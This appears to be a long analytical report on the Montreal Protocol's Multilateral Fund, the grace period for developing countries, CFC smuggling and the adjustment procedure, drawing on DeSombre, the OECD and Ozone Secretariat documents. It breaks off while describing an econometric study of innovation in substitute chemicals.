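China is much better evidence. It acceded to the Vienna Convention, which limits no chemicals, in September 1989, but stayed out of the Protocol for another 21 months, then accepted it and the London Amendment on the same day. The parties set the Fund's budget for 1991–93 at $160 million and assessed another $80 million to cover China and India, the two countries they most wanted to join. India's timing is harder to interpret, because it joined in the same month as Indonesia and Israel and about six months before the ban on exports to nonparties began. As a producer, though, India had less reason than most to worry about that ban.

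An extra $80 million over three years was cheap for two countries that might one day have used a third of the world's CFCs.

### How the Fund raises money and takes decisions

The Fund started work on an interim basis because the London Amendment, which gave it its legal basis, did not take effect until August 1992. The parties formally established the permanent fund that December.

Developed countries finance it according to the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget among its members. Since developing countries do not have to contribute, the shares of the others must be scaled up to make 100 per cent. If a country's share of the UN budget is $s_i$ and the Fund needs an amount $B$, the country owes roughly

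$$c_i = B \,\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where the sum runs over the contributing countries only. Suppose that these countries carry 80 per cent of the UN budget between them. A country with a 10 per cent share then owes an eighth of the Fund's budget, or $20 million of the first $160 million. The parties decide the actual percentages for each period, and a donor can give up to 20 per cent of its contribution as direct aid to a developing country.

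An Executive Committee of fourteen members approves the spending. Seven come from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and the chair rotates between the two groups. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes by double majority. If all fourteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes in favour, with at least four from each group. Seven developed members and three developing ones would make up the ten, but the proposal would still fail. (The OECD describes the rule as two-thirds of each group, which would be stricter. Article 10 requires two-thirds overall and a simple majority in each group.)

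DeSombre thinks this voting rule helped convince each group that the other could not make decisions alone. The rule seems to have served mainly as reassurance, because the parties have hardly ever come close to a vote. When two Eastern European candidates were competing for a seat on another of the treaty's committees in July 2026, a vote would have marked the parties' first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history, according to a draft meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat.

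### How a factory gets its money

Incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, compared with carrying on with the old chemical. Take a refrigerator factory that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-12 a year, with invented costs:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Equipment for the new chemical | $650,000 |
| Less: machines that the factory was about to replace anyway | −$200,000 |
| Extra price of the new chemical during the changeover | $50,000 |
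| Incremental cost | $500,000 |

The factory applies through its government, which first works with one of the Fund's four implementing agencies to study where the country's ozone-depleting chemicals come from, who uses them and how to reduce them. The study becomes the country programme, which the Executive Committee must approve. The four agencies are the World Bank, UNEP, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO).

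The agency then prepares a proposal for the factory. The owner would like to claim the full $650,000, but the Fund should pay nothing towards machines that were due for replacement. The Fund's secretariat checks the proposal and can send it back for revision. A subcommittee on project review examines it next, and the full committee decides whether to approve it. At its third meeting, in 1991, the committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted because it found them confusing and overlapping.

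Once the committee approves the $500,000, the agency pays it out with the agreement of the country's government. Some of it may well go back to a donor country. DeSombre notes that much of the Fund's money goes to companies in developed countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise, which gave those companies a reason to support the Fund.

The invented project costs $5,000 for each tonne of yearly consumption it ends. This is about the average for the World Bank's projects in 1997, as the OECD's figures for the agencies show:

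| Agency | Value of projects | Expected reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World Bank | $250 million | More than 50,000 weighted tonnes |
| UNDP | $158 million | 20,130 weighted tonnes a year |
| UNIDO | $111 million | More than 15,356 tonnes, unweighted |

UNEP's role was different. It helped 75 countries prepare their programmes and ran an information and training service.

UNDP's projects cost about $7,850 per tonne, over 50% more than the World Bank's, perhaps because the agencies had different mixes of factories and chemicals. Even UNDP's cost looks reasonable next to the US excise tax on CFC-12, which had reached $5.35 a pound, or about $11,800 a tonne, by 1995. An American user paid more in tax on one year's supply than the Fund paid to end the same annual use permanently.

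However, the Fund's projects were paid for slowly, which the OECD calls its main problem in the early years. By the end of June 1997, UNDP had paid out $62 million, less than two-fifths of the value of its projects. By early 1999, the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects, which it expected to end the consumption of more than 119,000 weighted tonnes. Only about a third of that reduction had happened by then.

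### Replenishments from 1991 to 2029

The parties top up the Fund every three years. They begin with a study of needs by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose terms of reference for the latest round are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. Then they negotiate. The first three rounds and the two most recent were as follows:

| Period | Amount agreed |
| --- | --- |
| 1991–93 | $160 million, plus $80 million for China and India |
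| 1994–96 | $510 million |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |
| 2024–26 | Just under $1 billion |
| 2027–29 | $695 million |

Not all the money in these totals is new, and donors do not always pay on time. By early 1999 developed countries had paid in more than $847 million, while the funding rounds through the end of that year totaled $1.29 billion. Some of the difference was not yet due, and some may have been carried over from one round to the next, so the difference does not show how much was overdue.

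The funding round agreed in 2023 was the Fund's largest ever, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. It reflected the Fund's added task of paying for cuts in HFCs, which warm the climate without harming ozone. By October 2026, the Fund had approved first-stage plans for these cuts in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in all (Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*, 2026).

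The latest round was much smaller. In Kigali on 7 November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–29. Only $360 million is new and $335 million is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The expert panel had estimated that the Fund needed between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to a Rwandan newspaper report in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Fund will have between 41 and 57 per cent of the panel's estimate.

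Many delegates complained that the sum did not reflect their growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), but the Secretariat calls the support "adequate" and notes that the package addresses the efficient use of unspent funds. With $335 million left over, the fund has evidently not been short of cash so far, and a donor could reasonably ask why it should give more before the fund spends that money. But the unspent money was already available when the panel published its estimate, and even with it added to the new contributions, the total is still more than half a billion dollars below the low end of the panel's range.

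### What happens if the money does not come

A developing country that joined in 1991 accepted limits that would bind it for decades in return for money that donors would have to renew every three years. In three paragraphs of Article 5, the London Amendment addresses the risk that donors would stop paying.

Under paragraph 5, developing countries' capacity to comply, and their compliance itself, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on money and technology. This could be read as a legal condition, so that a country need not comply if the donors fail to pay, or as a prediction that a country without money will be unable to comply. The ambiguity probably made it easier for both sides to sign.

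Paragraph 6 lets a country notify the Secretariat in writing if it has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot meet its limits because the money or technology was inadequate. The Secretariat must pass the notice on to the parties at once. At their next meeting, the parties must consider the case, with "due recognition" of paragraph 5, and decide what to do.

Under paragraph 7, nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country before the meeting that is to decide on its case. The parties can extend this protection, but without consensus an extension needs the double majority, so developing countries cannot grant one to each other over the donors' objections. After notifying, the country must still meet its limits, although it has a strong argument for more money or more time.

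The three paragraphs give donors more reason to pay in full. A government that has held back its contribution is in a weak position to accuse a recipient of breaking the treaty, and the procedure makes that argument public. The current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* shows that the parties have since extended the arrangement to the chemicals they added later, including HFCs, so they evidently found it tolerable.

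### The moral hazard objection

A country has less reason to avoid pollution if others will pay to clean it up. DeSombre raises two forms of this moral hazard. Developing countries may put off measures they would otherwise have paid for themselves, because they can persuade someone else to fund them. They may also build more CFC capacity during the grace period, use it for some years and then collect money for converting it. Because their limits are calculated from a baseline in the 1990s, consuming more in those years also gave them a higher allowance later.

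China showed that this could happen when it applied in 1996 for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's rules at first allowed this. The Executive Committee responded by requiring countries to show that their overall consumption of a chemical would fall if the Fund paid to close or convert a plant. It had already refused to pay for any plant built after August 1995. Such rules deal with the second form of the problem better than the first, because a committee can check when a factory was built but cannot easily tell what a government would have done without the Fund.

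A more basic reply is that the Fund should be compared with what China and India would have done without it. Paying them would have been wasteful if they had been ready to convert at their own expense, but they had stayed outside the treaty for years, with no limits at all, and showed no sign of joining on the 1987 terms. On this view, some overpayment was part of the price of getting them to accept a phase-out date. Fairness is also a reason for the donors to pay, since industries in developed countries had caused most of the damage, but it does nothing to reduce the bad incentive.

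DeSombre was more worried about the later years. As developed countries stopped making CFCs and developing countries made more, she expected bargaining power to shift toward the developing countries. She thought the large producers among them might demand ever higher payments or refuse to stop. In 1999 Malaysia was already warning that it would give up CFCs later than planned without more funding.

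The refusal never happened on a large scale. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far. The payments have not kept rising either. In 2026 the developing countries accepted a package well below both the previous round and the experts' estimate. The Fund may still have paid more than it had to in the 1990s, when its largest recipients could keep adding to the production it would later pay them to close.

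## China's CFC and halon growth during the grace period

China used 46,600 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986 and 90,900 in 1994, according to the OECD. This growth did not violate the Protocol, because China had joined in 1991 as a developing country and did not have to stop increasing its use of CFCs until July 1999, or of halons until 2002.

### Who qualified, and for how long

A developing country qualifies for the grace period if its yearly consumption of the original CFCs and halons is below 0.3 kilograms per person. The test applies on the day the Protocol takes effect for that country, or at any later time until 1 January 1999, which is how South Korea could lose the status and then regain it. A qualifying country may delay each control by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay, its only limit is the same 0.3 kilograms per person.

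When the delay ends, the country makes its cuts from a baseline, which is the lower of its average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kilograms per person. The 1987 wording of Article 5, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, already contains this formula, so governments knew eight years in advance which years would count, while developed countries had no such notice of their own baseline year.

The current text, also from the Ozone Secretariat, now includes a matching baseline for production. For the ten CFCs added in 1990, it sets a lower ceiling of 0.2 kilograms and a baseline of 1998–2000. In 1994 the parties also decided that a country could lose its special treatment if it failed to report its baseline data within a year after the Multilateral Fund approved its country programme.

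The dates for the five original CFCs, from UNEP's *Annex A*, and for halons, also from UNEP, are these:

| | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFC freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| CFC cuts before the phase-out | 75 per cent, January 1994 | 50 per cent, January 2005; 85 per cent, January 2007 |
| CFC phase-out | January 1996 | January 2010 |
| Halon freeze | January 1992 | January 2002 |
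| Halon cut before the phase-out | None | 50 per cent, January 2005 |
| Halon phase-out | January 1994 | January 2010 |

Both freezes come exactly ten years apart, but the phase-outs are fourteen years apart for CFCs and sixteen for halons. The ten-year delay runs from the London deadline of 2000. The parties later moved the developed countries' dates forward and left 2010 where it was. (Both groups can ask for exemptions for essential uses.)

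### What the ceiling allowed

If a country of one billion people uses 50,000 weighted tonnes a year, all of it CFCs, it uses 0.05 kilograms per person. It could legally increase its consumption sixfold, to 300,000 tonnes, or 0.3 kilograms per person. The European Community used 343,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986.

Whatever the country uses in 1995–97 then sets its later allowance. If the average for those years is $B$, it may use $B$ a year for the five and a half years from July 1999, half of $B$ in each of the next two years, and 15 per cent of $B$ in each of the last three:

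$$5.5B + 2(0.5B) + 3(0.15B) = 6.95B$$

Three choices give very different results:

| Average use in 1995–97 | Yearly limit from 1999 | From 2005 | From 2007 | Total allowed, July 1999 to 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 tonnes | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,500 | 347,500 |
| 150,000 tonnes | 150,000 | 75,000 | 22,500 | 1,042,500 |
| 300,000 tonnes | 300,000 | 150,000 | 45,000 | 2,085,000 |

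Each extra tonne a country used per year during the baseline period therefore let it use about seven more tonnes later. After the 85 per cent cut in 2007, a country that had grown to the ceiling could still use almost as much as a country that had never grown could use in 1999. A government that converted its factories before 1995 gave up this extra allowance.

### Growth between 1986 and 1994

No large country went anywhere near the ceiling. These are some of the OECD's figures for CFCs and halons together, in weighted tonnes:

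| | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95 per cent |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193 per cent |
| Philippines | 1,920 | 4,010 | +109 per cent |
| Indonesia | 1,710 | 2,880 | +69 per cent |
| Brazil | 11,300 | 7,780 | −31 per cent |
| European Community | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88 per cent |

China and India together added about 49,000 tonnes, roughly a sixth of what the European Community cut over the same years. World consumption was still falling fast, but by 1994 China alone used more than twice as much as the European Community. Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela used less than in 1986 although nothing yet required them to, so the grace period did not lead to growth everywhere.

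China had about 1.2 billion people in 1994 and used about 0.08 kilograms per person, a quarter of what it was allowed. India used less than 0.01 kilograms per person. The ceiling was so high that it hardly constrained either country.

Halons probably made up much of China's 1994 total of 90,900 weighted tonnes, in which each tonne of halon counts as three or more. The World Bank's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) puts the country's CFC output at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, its peak year. Unless China imported a lot of CFCs in 1994, halons must therefore have accounted for more than a third of that year's total. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons, and according to DeSombre, halon emissions were still rising by 3 per cent a year even though developed countries had stopped producing halons.

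The baseline rule and the promise of money for conversion rewarded growth, but the big producers may have grown for other reasons. China's CFC output peaked a year after the 1995–97 baseline period closed, not during it as we would expect if China had mainly wanted a high baseline. Growing demand for refrigerators and the closure of Western CFC plants in 1996 seem enough to explain most of the rise. The incentive to build factories is better documented. The OECD reports that some countries rapidly acquired production capacity to increase the compensation they could claim.

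### The halon plants

In July 1995, the Fund's Executive Committee decided not to consider projects to convert any capacity installed after 28 July of that year, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995). DeSombre gives the cut-off as August. The rule was already in place when China applied in 1996 for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others.

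But the cut-off date did not stop a country from claiming money to convert an old plant while it built new ones at its own expense. Suppose the Fund pays to convert an old plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of halon a year, and the same country opens a new plant that makes 1,500 tonnes. The Fund has paid for a cut of 1,000 tonnes, but the country's production has risen by 500 tonnes and the money has in effect helped to modernise the industry.

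DeSombre writes that developing countries could not build new plants after December 1995. That is hard to reconcile with China's application unless China had started its other plants earlier. The committee closed the loophole by paying only if the country's overall consumption of the chemical would fall.

The idea behind that rule had already appeared in the committee's 1995 report, which described national strategies for whole industries, meant to ensure that growth in one activity did not replace cuts in another. The committee had also approved $350,000 for further work on China's strategy. The halon case showed that the Fund could not judge one factory without knowing about the rest. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (1996), the committee asked every developing country that made the chemicals in 1996 to report its production by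 the end of that year and to prepare a phase-out plan for the whole industry. A team of local and international experts would audit each country's plants. Until the plans were ready, the committee would concentrate on paying for closures. In October the World Bank presented a plan to end halon use in China.

The committee also asked that each new project proposal explain how it would help the country meet the 1999 freeze. This gave countries a reason to cut consumption during the years used to set their baselines, but it didn't change the baseline formula.

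A separate rule reduced grants to factories that used the grace period to supply developed countries. The Fund paid in full if a factory sent no more than 10 per cent of its output to those countries, and nothing if it sent more than 70 per cent. Between those levels, it reduced the grant by the export share minus ten percentage points. A factory with costs of $500,000 that sent 40 per cent of its output there would lose 30 per cent of its grant and receive $350,000.

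### Smuggled CFCs and used refrigerators

After 1995, developed countries could make CFCs only for exempt uses and for export to developing countries, while factories in China, India and Mexico could keep making them for more than a decade. Many people in developed countries still wanted CFCs. About 90 per cent of American cars had air conditioning, and the older systems needed either more CFC or a conversion costing $200 to $800. According to DeSombre, a garage that bought smuggled CFCs could charge less than its competitors and still make as much as $2,000 on a canister.

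The OECD quotes *The Economist*'s estimate that smugglers moved 20,000 tonnes a year, about half of the European Union's recorded consumption in 1994. The figure is rough because nobody could measure the trade directly.

Smuggling was easy because so much of the trade was still legal. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits, and customs officers could hardly tell them from new ones. Smugglers could also declare that a cargo was only passing through an American port, then unload it there and never send it on.

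DeSombre attributes CFC smuggling less to the two timetables than to demand, especially because the American excise tax made legal CFCs expensive even before production stopped. She is probably right that a cheap supply would not have been enough by itself, but smuggling also required that someone still make CFCs. Some of the supply came from developing countries, but much of it apparently came from Russia, which had no grace period and ended production late.

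In 1997 the parties responded with the Montreal Amendment, which requires each member to license all imports and exports of the controlled substances. Officials can then compare the two countries' records and look for missing cargo if, for example, an exporter records 100 tonnes shipped to Panama but Panama records no arrival. The amendment also bars a country that still makes a chemical after its phase-out deadline from exporting used or recycled stocks of it, because those exports could conceal new production.

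The licensing system was weaker than some governments wanted. Exporters did not need the importing country's consent, and the treaty itself did not make unlicensed trade illegal. The parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that had no licensing system. The system also bound few states at first, since only 24 had ratified the amendment by September 1999. It gave customs officers better information, but it is hard to say how much smuggling it prevented, because demand would have fallen anyway. New cars no longer used CFCs, old ones were wearing out, and large industrial users avoided smuggled supplies, which were often impure.

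The two timetables also affected legal trade. There was a surplus of CFCs, although negotiators in 1987 had worried that developing countries would run short as Western production ended. In a 1995 draft decision published by UNEP, Brazil proposed that supplying "basic domestic needs" should not become a licence for developed countries to dump excess chemicals on developing ones.

African governments had a similar complaint about used refrigerators. A second-hand refrigerator is cheap, but its owner may need CFCs for years to repair it, and the importing country must eventually replace it. In 1997 the parties recommended labelling and controls on such equipment and asked developed countries to work with importing countries to control exports of used goods, but neither the recommendation nor the request was binding.

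China found that the delay could also hurt its exporters. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while the Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. According to the OECD, this helped persuade China to bring its own target for ending CFCs and halons forward to 2005.

### How the grace period ended

The freeze of July 1999 was the first limit developing countries had to meet, apart from the ceiling. Of the 60 countries whose programmes the Fund had approved by 1995, 46 planned to finish their phase-out before the 2010 deadline.

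Most of them seem to have met the freeze, but some did not. UNEP's *Decision XIII/16* lists fifteen countries that the parties presumed to be in breach in the first twelve months, including Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco and Bangladesh but not China or India. All fifteen had reported consumption above their baselines for 1999 or 2000 and then had not answered a request for figures for the exact period, so a few may have complied after all. UNEP's *Decision XIV/17* names four countries for the following year, and only Papua New Guinea is on both lists. UNEP's *Non-Compliance by Groups of Parties* shows that the parties took a similar decision about the period that began in July 2001.

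The parties kept funding these countries and treated them like any other member as long as they were working towards their limits. If a country failed to return to compliance in good time, the parties might stop other members from supplying it with CFCs. This would have applied the trade ban, designed for nonparties, to a member, and it was a serious threat to a country with no CFC factory of its own.

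China had little trouble with the later limits. On 1 July 2007 it closed five of its last six CFC plants, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline, though it had missed its own target of 2005. Its CFC output fell to about 550 tonnes a year, all for asthma inhalers and similar medical uses. It had already closed 31 other CFC and halon factories with help from the Fund, and had recently stopped making halons for uses that would release them into the air. After the closures, the World Bank named India and South Korea as the leading producers in the region, with about 15,000 tonnes a year between them.

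Xinhua's *China honors promise to phase out CFC* (2007) reports that the six plants had a total capacity of 122,000 tonnes. If that figure covers only CFCs, it was more than twice China's highest annual CFC production. The spare capacity fits the OECD's point about countries building factories to claim compensation, but companies that expected the market to keep growing would also have overbuilt.

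Shortly before developing countries' next freeze, on HCFCs in 2013, the Protocol's executive secretary announced that all 183 parties that had reported data were in full compliance. So developing countries met the 2010 phase-out, at least by their own figures. Those figures did not include the CFC-11 that factories in eastern China later made illegally.

### Whether a shorter delay was possible

If China had followed the developed countries' schedule, it would have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses in January 1996. Its production peaked at 55,000 tonnes a year, so the extra CFCs it made between then and July 2007 came to at most about 630,000 tonnes. That is less than the United States and the European Community together consumed in 1986, before the treaty, when they used 707,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons. China's extra halons would add a good deal to its total, and production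 in India and elsewhere would add more to the effect of the delay.

China probably would not have accepted the shorter schedule that would have prevented this large amount of damage. DeSombre argues that the treaty was politically impossible without different dates for developing countries. China and India stayed out even when offered a ten-year delay, so it is hard to believe that they would have joined on harsher terms in 1987.

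The argument is weaker for the 1990s, because by then substitutes had turned out cheaper than expected, the Fund was paying for conversion, and most of the countries with approved programmes planned to finish early. The OECD thought more money would have allowed faster phase-outs. But the Fund was slow to deliver even the cuts it had paid for, and fifteen countries apparently could not manage a freeze even after ten years. Some of them might have left or ignored the treaty if the parties had made the 2010 deadline several years earlier.

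The choice of baseline is harder to defend than the length of the delay, because it rewarded countries for using more, but the alternatives also had problems. India used about three grams per person in 1986, while the European Community used about a kilogram. A 1986 baseline for everyone would have permanently limited India to less than a hundredth of the European Community's level per person. A fixed allowance per person would have removed the reward for growth but been far too generous to countries that used little. At 0.1 kilograms per person, a third of the actual ceiling, India could have used about 90,000 tonnes a year, about thirteen times its 1994 use.

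## How the phase-out of CFCs was brought forward without new ratifications

The gap between developed and developing countries' deadlines grew because the parties twice brought forward the dates for developed countries. In 1987 those countries had promised to halve their CFC consumption by the middle of 1998. By November 1992 they had agreed to end it by 1996. The parties made the changes through the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9), so no parliament had to ratify them.

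DeSombre finds it "astonishing" that scholars have written so little about this procedure, since environmental treaties normally change in one of two other ways. Either a commission makes new rules that states may opt out of, or each state must ratify each change.

### The procedure in Article 2(9)

The parties must base any adjustment on a review informed by expert panels. Article 6 required them to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of specialists in the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the panels have a year to report.

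The secretariat must send the proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote "as a last resort". The proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and must also meet a second condition, which changed in 1990.

The UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, notifies all governments of the decision. Six months after this notification, the decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, unless it sets another date. For example, the parties adopted adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The depositary's notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), went out on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August.

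### Who could block an adjustment

The second condition in the 1987 text required the states in favour to account for at least half of the parties' consumption, so the United States and the European Community could together block any adjustment.

The first adjustment, in London in 1990, had to meet an even stricter test. It replaced the planned cut to 50 per cent, which Article 2(4) allowed parties to change only with the support of those with two-thirds of the consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/1* cites both paragraphs. The United States used about a third of the world's CFCs, and China and India were still outside the treaty, so it could probably have blocked the London adjustment by itself.

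The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among the developing and the developed parties that vote. Suppose that 150 states vote, 110 of them developing and 40 developed. A proposal needs 100 votes in all, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Twenty developed countries can block it. Fifty-one developing countries can also block it, because the other 59 and all 40 developed countries have only 99 votes.

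In this example, the two-thirds rule already in the 1987 text gives the developing countries their veto. The separate majorities mainly protect the developed countries, which are too few to block a decision otherwise. The developing countries won the new rule as a concession, but the developed countries probably needed it more in the long run. The old consumption test would not have protected them for long, because after 1996 nearly all the remaining CFC consumption was in developing countries.

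The parties have apparently never voted on an adjustment, since a vote on a committee seat at their July 2026 meeting would have been their first failure to reach consensus. They may still have disagreed about adjustments, because they can drop a proposal that lacks consensus. According to the trade publication Refindustry, they did so at the same meeting with a proposal to bring nitrous oxide under the Protocol.

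### A listed chemical and a new one

Controlling nitrous oxide would have needed an amendment, because it is not on the treaty's lists. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to end the use of CFC-12, which the treaty had covered since 1987, and of methyl chloroform, a solvent that needed an amendment because the treaty had not covered it.

The parties brought forward the phase-out of CFC-12 through an adjustment, which took effect on 7 March 1991 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1991). The new schedule bound every party a little over eight months after the meeting that adopted it.

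The parties needed the London Amendment to limit methyl chloroform. It took more than two years to enter into force and then bound only the states that had ratified it. DeSombre counts 136 of them in September 1999, nine years after the London meeting, when the Protocol had 170 parties. The other 34 still had no obligation to limit methyl chloroform, although the trade restrictions gave them a reason to accept one.

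Once a chemical is on the list, its limits can change much faster. The London Amendment gave developed countries until 2005 to phase out methyl chloroform. Two years later, in Copenhagen, the parties moved the date to 1996 by adjustment, as the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) shows. At the same meeting, they had to use an amendment to add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide.

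The founders may also have wanted a shortcut for adding new chemicals. Article 2(10) of the 1987 text provided that a decision to add one "shall become effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. But the article also referred to the ordinary amendment procedure, so its meaning was unclear. In London, the parties deleted the sentence about the vote, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990).

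### From half to zero

The table gives the yearly limit on the five original CFCs for a developed country with a baseline of 100 units. The later columns follow the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

| Period | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
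| January 1990 to June 1993 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| July to December 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| January 1997 to June 1998 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| July 1998 to December 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total allowed, 1990–2000 | 875 | 645 | 450 |

Under the 1987 text, the country could use 875 units over the eleven years (three and a half years at 100 units a year, five at 80 and two and a half at 50). Under the Copenhagen schedule, it could use 450 (four years at 100, two at 25 and five at zero). The two adjustments together cut the total by 425 units, or nearly half. The difference kept growing after 2000, because the 1987 text would have allowed another 50 units every year with no end date.

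The London schedule was looser than the original in one respect, because it dropped the cut to 80 per cent due in July 1993. For the next eighteen months, a country could have used more CFCs than the 1987 text allowed. The Copenhagen schedule shortened this period to six months.

Halons went further, since the 1987 text only froze them. With a baseline of 100, a developed country could have used 900 units between 1992 and 2000. The London adjustment required a 50 per cent cut in 1995 and a phase-out in 2000, which brought the total down to 550. Copenhagen moved the phase-out to January 1994, leaving 200. (DeSombre gives the Copenhagen halon dates as a cut to 25 per cent in 1994 and a phase-out in 1996, but those are the dates for CFCs.)

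Under the Copenhagen text, a developed country's factories could keep making up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output even after a phase-out, to supply developing countries.

According to Hansard (1990), the European Community went to London in 1990 seeking to halve CFC use by 1991–92 and end it by 1997, "or at least before 2000". The parties adopted a slower schedule but agreed to review it in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. In 1992 they chose an earlier date than the Community had sought. The Community's consumption had fallen so far by 1994 that the new limits probably confirmed cuts already well under way in some member states.

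### The HCFC schedule and the other adjustments

The CFC adjustments of 1990 and 1992 mostly affected developed countries. In September 2007 the parties used the same procedure on HCFCs, and this time most of the extra cuts applied to developing countries. An older consolidated text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), gives the previous schedule for developed countries, and the Vienna adjustments give the one for developing countries.

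| | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developed countries, limit for 2010–14 | 35 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Developed countries, phase-out | 2030, with only 0.5 per cent for servicing from 2020 | 2020, with 0.5 per cent for servicing until 2030 |
| Developing countries, freeze | 2016, at the 2015 level | 2013, at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries, cuts before the phase-out | None | 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020, 67.5 per cent in 2025 |
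| Developing countries, phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5 per cent for servicing until 2040 |

For a developed country with a baseline of 100 units, the new schedule cut the total allowed from 2010 to 2029 from 230 units to 180. The change in the phase-out date made almost no difference, because the old schedule already left only 0.5 per cent for the last ten years. For a developing country with the same baseline, the total allowed from 2016 to 2039 fell from 2,400 units to about 870.

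The change was even larger than that comparison suggests, because the old rule took 2015 as the baseline, and a developing country could have raised its allowance by using more HCFCs until the end of that year. The adjustment moved the baseline to years that began only sixteen months later, which left countries much less time to build factories just to raise their limits.

By June 2026 the parties had adopted adjustments at seven meetings, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*:

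| Meeting | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons phased out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons phased out by 1994; CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide phased out by 2010 in developed countries; HCFCs by 2040 in developing ones |
| Montreal, 1997 | Production baselines for developing countries; earlier dates for methyl bromide |
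| Beijing, 1999 | Shrinking allowances for production to supply developing countries |
| Montreal, 2007 | Earlier dates for HCFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | A few more uses of HCFCs permitted after 2020, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment |

The parties can also use the procedure to relax a limit, as they did in Quito. In Vienna they used it to confirm that the developing countries' ten-year delay ran from the London dates.

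### Why governments agreed to tighter limits

Governments that had settled for a 50 per cent cut in 1987 wanted a full phase-out three years later. An easy procedure cannot explain this change, but better science partly does. In March 1988 scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. The panels then reported such findings to the parties on a fixed timetable and advised them on which uses of CFCs industry could replace and how soon. A government that opposed a faster schedule had to explain why it disagreed with experts it had helped to appoint.

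The parties could also agree to a limit of zero without knowing that every use had a replacement. In 1992 they set up a process for reviewing requests for essential-use exemptions, and DeSombre reports that they rejected a number of these requests. A country with no good alternative for its asthma inhalers could ask for an exemption, so it had less reason to hold up the phase-out for refrigerators and solvents.

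Industry's interests also changed. Once a CFC producer had built a plant for a substitute, cheap CFCs competed with its new product, so an earlier phase-out brought it customers sooner. The same interest may have delayed the phase-out of HCFCs, substitutes that also damage the ozone layer. A company that had just invested in HCFCs would have wanted to sell them for many years, and the 1992 schedule let it do so until 2030.

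### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

Some writers think the substitutes were ready before the treaty, which would mean the parties were only catching up with industry. The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) by counting American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 CFC substitutes, all HCFCs or HFCs. She took 12 of these from an industry report of December 1988 and two from histories of the negotiations.

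Counts rose sharply after 1987, but research on other chemicals might have grown too. Dugoua therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the substitutes with the change in a control group over the same years. Her controls were hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses many of them in similar ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone. She chose the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to the substitutes'. For chemical $m$ in year $t$, she estimated

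$$\text{Count}_{mt} = \alpha + \beta_0 (D_m \times \text{Post}_t) + \lambda_m + \lambda_t + \gamma_t X_{mt} + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

Here $D_m$ is 1 for a substitute and 0 for a control, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after 1987. The $\lambda$ terms remove fixed differences between chemicals and between years, and $X_{mt}$ describes the subjects of the documents that mention the chemical. The main coefficient, $\beta_0$, is the number of extra documents per substitute per year.

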